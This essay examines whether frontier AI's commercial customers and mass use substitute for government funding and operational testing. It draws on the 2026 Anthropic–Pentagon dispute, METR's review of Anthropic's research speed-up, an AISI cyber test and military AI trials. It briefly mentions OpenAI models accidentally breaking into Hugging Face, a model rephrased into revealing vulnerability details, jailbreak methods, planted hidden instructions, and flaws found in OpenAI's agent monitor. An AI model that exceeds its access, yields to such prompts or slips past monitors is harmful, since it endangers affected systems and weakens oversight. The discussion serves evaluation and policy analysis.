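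The Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October, after missing an end-of-August target. Claude was part of too many systems to remove quickly, including one that the software company Palantir runs to sort and analyze intelligence. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on BBC reporting, adds that the Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI in the meantime. Fortune reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the department was offering its staff ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini.

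The Pentagon could do this because several companies had built rival models for commercial customers.

### Anthropic's revenue before and after the ban

The dispute is a rough natural experiment on whether frontier AI depends on the Pentagon. A single-buyer program ends when its buyer leaves. If frontier AI depended on the Pentagon in the same way, Anthropic should have shrunk or at least stopped growing.

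| Period | Main events in the dispute | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | Negotiations over military use | $2.0 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Ban and designation; California judge blocks them | $4.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Washington court refuses to pause the second designation; Pentagon moves most work elsewhere | $11.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | One court rules for Anthropic, the other for the Pentagon | $17.0 billion |

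Anthropic's first-half revenue was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, according to figures in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Its run rate was still rising at the end of October, several weeks after the Pentagon, its most powerful customer, had stopped using Claude. Revenue from other customers more than made up for the loss.

Almost any company can survive losing less than 1 percent of its revenue, so Anthropic's survival after the government left shows less about its dependence on governments than it seems to. Nobody could know in advance, however, whether other customers would be scared off. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the ban, many of them alarmed, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Any other sales Anthropic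 lost this way were too small to stop its growth.

OpenAI offers a crude comparison. It announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and Anthropic had none. Yet according to Epoch AI's estimates and Anthropic's own figures, OpenAI's run rate roughly doubled in the first eight months of 2026, while Anthropic's grew about sevenfold. The Pentagon's favor evidently affected sales much less than other factors did.

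Coding tools were probably the main reason for Anthropic's growth. Businesses were already buying them quickly before the dispute began, two-thirds of the way through the first quarter. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate more than tripled between February and late May, to over $47 billion, and names the company's coding product, Claude Code, as one of the main reasons.

Publicity may have helped Anthropic a little. The day after the ban, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to journalist Barbara Booth. Some people presumably downloaded it because they admired Anthropic's refusal or had just heard of the company. But free downloads bring in no money by themselves, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large businesses.

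Revenue growth also doesn't rule out damage from the ban. If Anthropic's second-quarter revenue would have been $13 billion without the dispute, the ban cost it more than $1.4 billion, even though revenue still more than doubled from the quarter before. Delayed harm could also account for some of the slowdown in the third quarter. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute might lead customers to postpone purchases or ask for extra contractual protection.

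### Why a wider ban could have been much worse

Anthropic faced Hegseth's full ban for only 27 days, from his announcement to the California judge's order. The order let the Pentagon stop buying Claude but prevented it from forcing other companies to do the same. The natural experiment therefore tested only the loss of one customer, rather than a ban that would have cut Anthropic off from everyone who works with the military.

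Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. They also rent computing power to Anthropic and handle nearly half of its sales. If Hegseth had enforced his announcement as worded, each company would have had to choose between Anthropic and the US military. Anthropic might have lost much of its computing power and many of its sales within weeks, even though its commercial customers were as satisfied as before.

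Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its run rate in February was less than $16 billion, so even a $2 billion loss would have been more than an eighth of that. The estimate is plausible because it counts sales to contractors and other businesses that the government could scare away, as well as sales to the government itself, though companies have a motive to overstate harm when they ask a judge for help.

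A government rule can quickly take an AI product off the market. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all its customers to be sure of complying. Roytburg cites media reports that the order followed a test in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and pointed out that rival models could find them too.

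The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic made the models available again. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors about similar future orders. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the company's prospectus.

The government has affected Anthropic more as a regulator than as a customer. The Pentagon needed seven months to remove Claude from its own systems, and its departure made no visible difference to Anthropic's sales. But government regulation caused Anthropic to withdraw its best products from customers around the world in a single announcement. No federal official can sustain frontier AI the way the Army sustained Future Combat Systems, but one may be able to stop an AI company even when its customers are satisfied.

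The June order could affect other labs even though it named only Anthropic's models. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune that OpenAI might think twice before releasing its next model, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. The commercial-origin reply relies on falling sales as a warning that a product is failing, but a drop in sales after such an order would be weak evidence of how well the models worked.

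### The race with China as a selling point

Some skeptics can accept the points above about sales and still think governments inflate expectations. A president who announces a data-center project at the White House or compares an AI program to the Manhattan Project tells investors that the technology is historic and that the state wants it to succeed. Such statements cost much less than buying a weapon and can influence more people.

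The expectation of a government rescue could also make investments look safer. Suppose investors can put $100 into a data center that has a 40 percent chance of returning $250 and a 60 percent chance of returning nothing. On average they get back $100, so they have no reason to take the risk. If they believe the government would rescue the industry and refund half their money if the investment failed, the average return rises to $130 and the investment looks attractive, even though the technology hasn't changed.

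OpenAI came close to asking for such a promise in November 2025, when its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of its data centers. Friar soon withdrew the remark, and Altman wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. Given how much the government talks about the AI race, investors may still doubt that it would let a leading company fail.

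Competition with China gives AI companies a reason to ask for government help that isn't obviously selfish. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to let American companies train models on copyrighted work, arguing that they would otherwise lose the race to Chinese developers, who faced no such limit. In October it asked the government to extend a tax credit to AI data centers and warned that China was adding electricity capacity far faster than the United States. Granting either request would save OpenAI money, but its arguments might also be correct, since China was building more power plants.

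The government has adopted much of the same language. In July 2025 the White House published its AI plan under the title *Winning the Race*, and promised faster permits for data centers and power lines. The plan combined talk of a race with China with policies the companies wanted, as Lindsay's account of the companies' motives would predict. But the administration had its own reasons to want these policies, so the plan doesn't show that the companies persuaded it.

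Export controls are harder to classify. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has since relaxed some limits. Anthropic has publicly supported these controls. They protect American labs from competition by making it harder for Chinese labs to train large models, but they also reduce the number of chips Nvidia can sell. An executive who supports them could be defending the country, the company, or both, and their public statements probably wouldn't show which.

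The evidence that talk of a race raises valuations is much weaker. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a lower cost. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, because investors worried that AI companies would need fewer of its chips. If investors mainly valued American AI companies as competitors in a race, they might have bought more shares in the expectation of more government support. Fear of China may lower a company's share price even if it helps the company in Congress.

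Anthropic's valuation supports the same conclusion. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, shortly before the ban. It went public in November at nearly four times that value, while one of the Pentagon's designations was still in effect. Investors who cared mainly about political favor should have become more cautious during those months. But this is evidence only about the government's favor toward one company. Anthropic still benefited from federal policies that help the whole American industry, such as limits on selling chips to its Chinese rivals.

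The government does support the industry, and the companies use the race with China to ask for more support. It is uncertain whether this has made investors believe more strongly in AGI. Anthropic's rapid sales growth would have given investors good reason to value it highly, whatever any president said about China.

"Commercial origin" accurately describes frontier AI's sales. Governments buy so little of it that a defender of the reply can safely contrast Anthropic with a contractor whose only customer is the Pentagon. The phrase mostly fits present funding too, though state funds from Singapore and the Gulf have joined private investors, and the research began with public money. It doesn't fit political support. The US government provides sites, restricts foreign competitors and tells the public that the country must win, and in 2026 it also tried to cut one of the leading companies off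 from its customers. A defender who argues that AGI forecasts deserve more trust because the state has kept out of AI would have to ignore most of this. The defender would do better to point to the companies' commercial customers.

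## Whether mass use replaces formal testing

More than a billion people use frontier AI, and any of them can post a chatbot's mistakes online within a minute. Congress had no such check on the 1984 missile test and learned only ten years later that engineers had made the target easier to see. Defenders of the commercial-origin reply can argue that public use exposes AI's failures in a way that closed trials did not for missile defense, and they are partly right. But the public can try only what companies release, and someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email isn't trying to defeat it, as an enemy would.

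### What everyday use reveals

Large numbers of users are good at finding common mistakes, an advantage the Army's interceptor lacked with only four flights. If a model mishandles one request in a thousand in a particular way, a team that tries 500 requests before release has about a 39 percent chance of seeing the problem. If customers then make ten million requests a day, the model will make the mistake about 10,000 times a day, and somebody will probably complain.

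Users also try things that testers wouldn't think of. They write in rare dialects, upload photos of crumpled receipts, and ask for help with software that has been obsolete for twenty years. If a company claimed its model could translate Welsh and the translations were nonsense, Welsh speakers would soon complain.

### What users miss

Mass use doesn't reveal every error an AI makes, because users often can't check its output. The people who most need a Welsh translation can't read Welsh, so they can't tell whether the translation is right. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They hadn't noticed, but the opposing lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. Most uses of AI have no opposing side to check the output. A manager who reads an AI summary instead of a long report won't find out if the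 summary leaves out the most important page.

Mass use produces rare failures more often than any laboratory could, but it doesn't always reveal them. If a model does something dangerous once in ten million conversations, and people hold a billion conversations a day with it, the failure will happen about 100 times a day. Each affected user sees it once and may blame their own wording, and only the company has the records that could show the pattern.

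Mass use also doesn't test a model in situations that never come up in its conversations. Recipe requests don't show how a model would read radar data while an enemy is jamming the radar. Similarly, ordinary chats give a model little chance to break into another company's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models did this by accident to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent this.

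Some members of the public behave like opponents. Hobbyists compete to get past chatbots' safeguards and publish the methods that work, which lets the companies fix them. But a foreign intelligence service that found a reliable method would keep it secret until it was worth using, so public use tends to expose the weaknesses that attackers are willing to share.

### Capabilities the public can't try

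Companies sometimes sell a product while holding back its strongest abilities. When OpenAI announced the broad release of its Astra model, it at first limited the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). While that limit was in place, even widespread public use could not show how good those capabilities were.

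Companies also use models internally before releasing them, and these unreleased models matter most to forecasts of AGI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could think that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. He says the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. If he is right, the public can't test the best evidence that AGI is near.

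This secrecy usually doesn't last. If a company boasts about an unreleased model in March and starts selling it in September, customers can then check the claims, whereas the Pentagon could keep a missile's performance secret for decades. But policymakers who have to act in March can't wait for customers to test the model, and by September the company will have a newer one to make claims about.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

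METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizons, got an unusually close look at such evidence in 2026, when its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models at no charge but did not pay it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

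METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The estimate means that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress, at its old pace, in a single year, not that its models had become twice as capable.

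The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Anthropic's models are also running out of room to improve on many of the tests. Someone with only the public evidence could reasonably believe that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled.

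METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". METR was unsure how far the results applied to less clearly defined work.

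Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. This included estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

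Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence does. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so publishing it might not settle the question.

Other details in Bot Mutiny's account show how much METR's work depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that a member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It added that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. A Pentagon testing office that depends on weapons developers for money and expertise has a similar problem.

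### What Anthropic told the public in August

METR also saw the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

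The public wording was consistent with the company's best guess, but it probably led readers to imagine a smaller number. Unlike most defense hype, it was misleading because it made Anthropic's AI sound less powerful. A company may have reasons to do this. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold.

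A company can have a motive to exaggerate an ability to investors and to understate the same ability to people worried about safety. Outsiders who know only that the company has an interest can't tell which way to correct its claims.

### The withheld cryptography findings

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted the US government about what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

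The British government had confirmed part of this two days earlier. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he said the discovery concerned algorithms now in use but would not identify them. His agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. He referred questions about who made it to the US National Security Agency, which had already said that AI companies had reported it.

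Whitehouse therefore vouched for the mathematics but left open how much of the work the models had done. That share matters most for AGI forecasts, because a model that found a major flaw after a one-line request would be far more impressive than one that checked calculations for a team of expert cryptographers. The companies' statement is consistent with either case, because it credits researchers who were testing models.

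The companies' plans also suggest that they take the weaknesses seriously. Both intend to move their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, and a company would be unlikely to take on that much work so soon just for publicity. But the British agency did not change its timetable, under which organizations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

### How this secrecy compares with classified programs

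The cryptography announcement looks a lot like news from a classified program. The companies reported a striking result, officials vouched for it, and nobody else could see the evidence. The companies also stood to gain from being believed, because Anthropic's shares had been trading for only sixteen days and OpenAI was planning its own public offering.

There are legitimate reasons to keep an attack secret until people can protect themselves, just as there were reasons to hide an interceptor's weaknesses from the Soviet Union. But in 1984 that secrecy also left Congress uninformed, and the same could happen with frontier AI without anyone intending it.

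Defenders of the commercial-origin reply can answer that AI companies often publish work that outsiders can check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that a model had helped find, neither of which affected systems in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

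The attack on HAWK is easier for others to check than the AES result. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK, which runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, is extremely easy to verify. Anthropic can share the code, and anyone can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a more subtle speed-up. A proof that a computer can check may help in such cases, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem describes the real problem, because even a flawless proof is no use if it describes a different one.

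Companies could sometimes prove they can do something without explaining how they do it. If Anthropic could forge digital signatures, a skeptic might give it a public key and a message and ask for a valid signature, which would be hard to fake. But this test might not suit the December findings, because it would reveal which algorithm was weak, and an attack that poses no immediate threat may be too slow to carry out.

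Outside evaluators provide another check, and they have been willing to criticize. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with vague questions. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks looking for flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live system, though METR hasn't verified this.

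Military programs also had critics with access. GAO's auditors challenged the claims for missile defense, and federal law backed their requests for records, whereas METR sees only what a company agrees to show it. But METR published its findings a week after it finished work at Anthropic, and companies let it examine research still under way. Investigators looked into the 1984 test only after former officials made accusations in a newspaper. The best arrangement would combine METR's speed with GAO's legal powers. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence, which would be a step in that direction.

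The comparison with classified programs fits some claims much better than others. Nobody has to trust Anthropic about HAWK. People do have to trust METR about the pace of Anthropic's research, but METR has less to gain than Anthropic. For the December findings, they have to trust the companies and two governments that share intelligence.

### A British government test

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In December 2026 it reported how OpenAI's models had performed on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in.

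GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, so the test distinguished a weaker model from a stronger one.

The conditions favored the model. The institute had switched off safeguards that limit what the public version will do, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is good evidence of a large advance in ability, but it doesn't show that a customer could use the version on sale to break into a well-defended company. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency still told organizations to reassess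 how well they could withstand an attack.

Public use could not have produced this evidence, because the public only has the model with its safeguards in place. The institute also had no product to sell, and it stated the limits of its test at the time.

### What operational testing would add

Zero Energy was a realistic test in some ways, but nobody was defending the network. An operational test would include defenders who notice the intrusion, disconnect machines and set traps.

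The same idea applies to a chatbot that helps soldiers. Suppose the Army wanted one to help a brigade's intelligence staff find enemy artillery. Testers would give it to ordinary soldiers with ordinary training, on the kind of network they would have in the field, which might fail when they most needed it. Another team would play the enemy by sending false radio messages and planting documents with hidden instructions for the model. Another staff would do the same job without AI. The testers would compare how many guns each staff found and how long it took, instead of grading the chatbot's answers.

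The enemy team can greatly change the result. Suppose the AI is right about 98 percent of suspected gun positions in peacetime exercises, compared with 95 percent for people. The enemy then discovers a decoy that always fools the AI and uses it for half of the positions. The AI's accuracy falls to about 49 percent, while its users still expect 98. Years of use by satisfied customers would not reveal this weakness, because none of them had an enemy building decoys.

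Congress created an independent Pentagon office in 1983 to oversee operational testing. By law, a major weapons program must complete this testing before full production, and the office reports the results to Congress. A commercial chatbot subscription generally isn't a major weapons program, so it can spread through the military without completing such testing.

### How widely the Pentagon uses commercial AI

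In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. About 1.5 million people had used it by June 2026, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). In September, Graham (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) reported more than 2 million users in a week, or roughly two-thirds of the approximately 3 million military and civilian staff with access. Only about one in six of those with access used it heavily, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026).

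Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon added ChatGPT for unclassified work at the end of August, after months of security testing. Such tests usually check whether data could leak or outsiders could get in, so a product can pass them and still give bad advice.

Most of the known uses are office work, where a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. But officials have said this work includes using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, which are one way legislators learn whether weapons work. If a model leaves a failed test out of a summary, the officer who sends the report and the legislator who reads it might not notice.

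Commercial models have also been used well beyond office work. Before the Pentagon stopped using Claude, it was part of a Palantir system for analyzing intelligence, where an overlooked error could affect decisions about whom to attack.

### Testing staff, rules and results

The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent testing while expanding its use of AI. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the operational testing office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office did redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but the office has fewer people to check them independently, and it covers ships, aircraft and missiles as well as AI.

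In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to make new frontier models available within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", and he listed testing among the obstacles that officials should deal with urgently. Thirty days is long enough to repeat a standard set of test questions but probably not to plan a field exercise, train soldiers and analyze the results. Autonomous weapons face stricter rules under a Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, that calls for realistic operational testing before the weapons are fielded.

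Hegseth has a practical reason to hurry. The labs release new models every few months, so a test that takes a year would describe a model that nobody uses anymore. Testers could reduce this problem by running a full exercise once for each important job and then, whenever a new model arrives, repeating only the parts where results are most likely to change, though this would require more testers.

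Published results on how well AI performs in military work are scarce and mixed. In January 2025 the Pentagon's AI office reported on a trial in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on two military medical tasks, summarizing notes and answering medical questions. They recorded more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The trial shows how much professionals can find when asked to look for problems, though it doesn't give an error rate.

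The Air Force has tested AI tools that suggest how to respond to events in a simulated battle. In one 2025 experiment, the AI produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while people took around 16 minutes to produce three. A Space Force general who described the results said that not all of the AI's plans were workable. In another round, the Air Force judged 97 percent of the best tool's solutions workable, compared with 48 percent of the people's. This comparison favors the tools because it sets the best of several against people in general. The Air Force also sponsored the experiment and reported the results itself.

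### The argument that military AI is undertested

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that commercial models are entering military use without meeting the standards that apply to other dangerous systems. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped develop the study of nuclear risk. Starr thought engineers should estimate how dangerous a technology was and society should decide how much danger to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life.

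No government has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety groups have filled the gap, using fear of China to justify faster adoption and weaker standards. They also accuse both of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing their definitions. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company that tests a general-purpose model and calls the result a safety case hasn't shown that the model is safe for a use such as choosing targets, because nobody specified that use or how many errors would be acceptable.

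They reject the common suggestion that an AI is good enough if it makes no more mistakes than an average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This matters especially when many units use the same model. Suppose 100 analysts each miss 2 percent of threats, but different ones, so a colleague will often catch what one of them misses. A model that misses only 1 percent could be more dangerous if it misses the same threats at all 100 desks, and an enemy who found out which threats it misses could exploit that everywhere at once.

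Supporters of rapid adoption can reply that if a model would help medics save lives, a year of extra testing could lead to more deaths than the model's mistakes would. Soldiers already rely on tired colleagues whom nobody holds to Starr's standard, so comparing AI with people seems fair when a commander has to choose between them. Graham reports that in September the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", but he was talking about building AI rather than fielding it. The military could use a model widely for paperwork and still require a full operational test before the model helps choose targets.

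The critics' main argument holds even if their evidence is old. Khlaaf and Myers West wrote in 2025 that military AI had shown no definable success, and both the Air Force's results and Zero Energy suggest that models have improved a great deal since. But a more capable model is more tempting to use in dangerous jobs, and the Pentagon still needs to decide how many mistakes it will accept in each job and then measure how many the model makes.

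Nobody had done this for autonomous weapons when Amodei and Hegseth clashed over whether the military could use Claude in them. Khlaaf and Myers West would presumably object to letting a company's chief executive or a hurried official decide such a question alone. Claude's use by millions of customers couldn't settle it either, because none of them had used Claude to fight a war.
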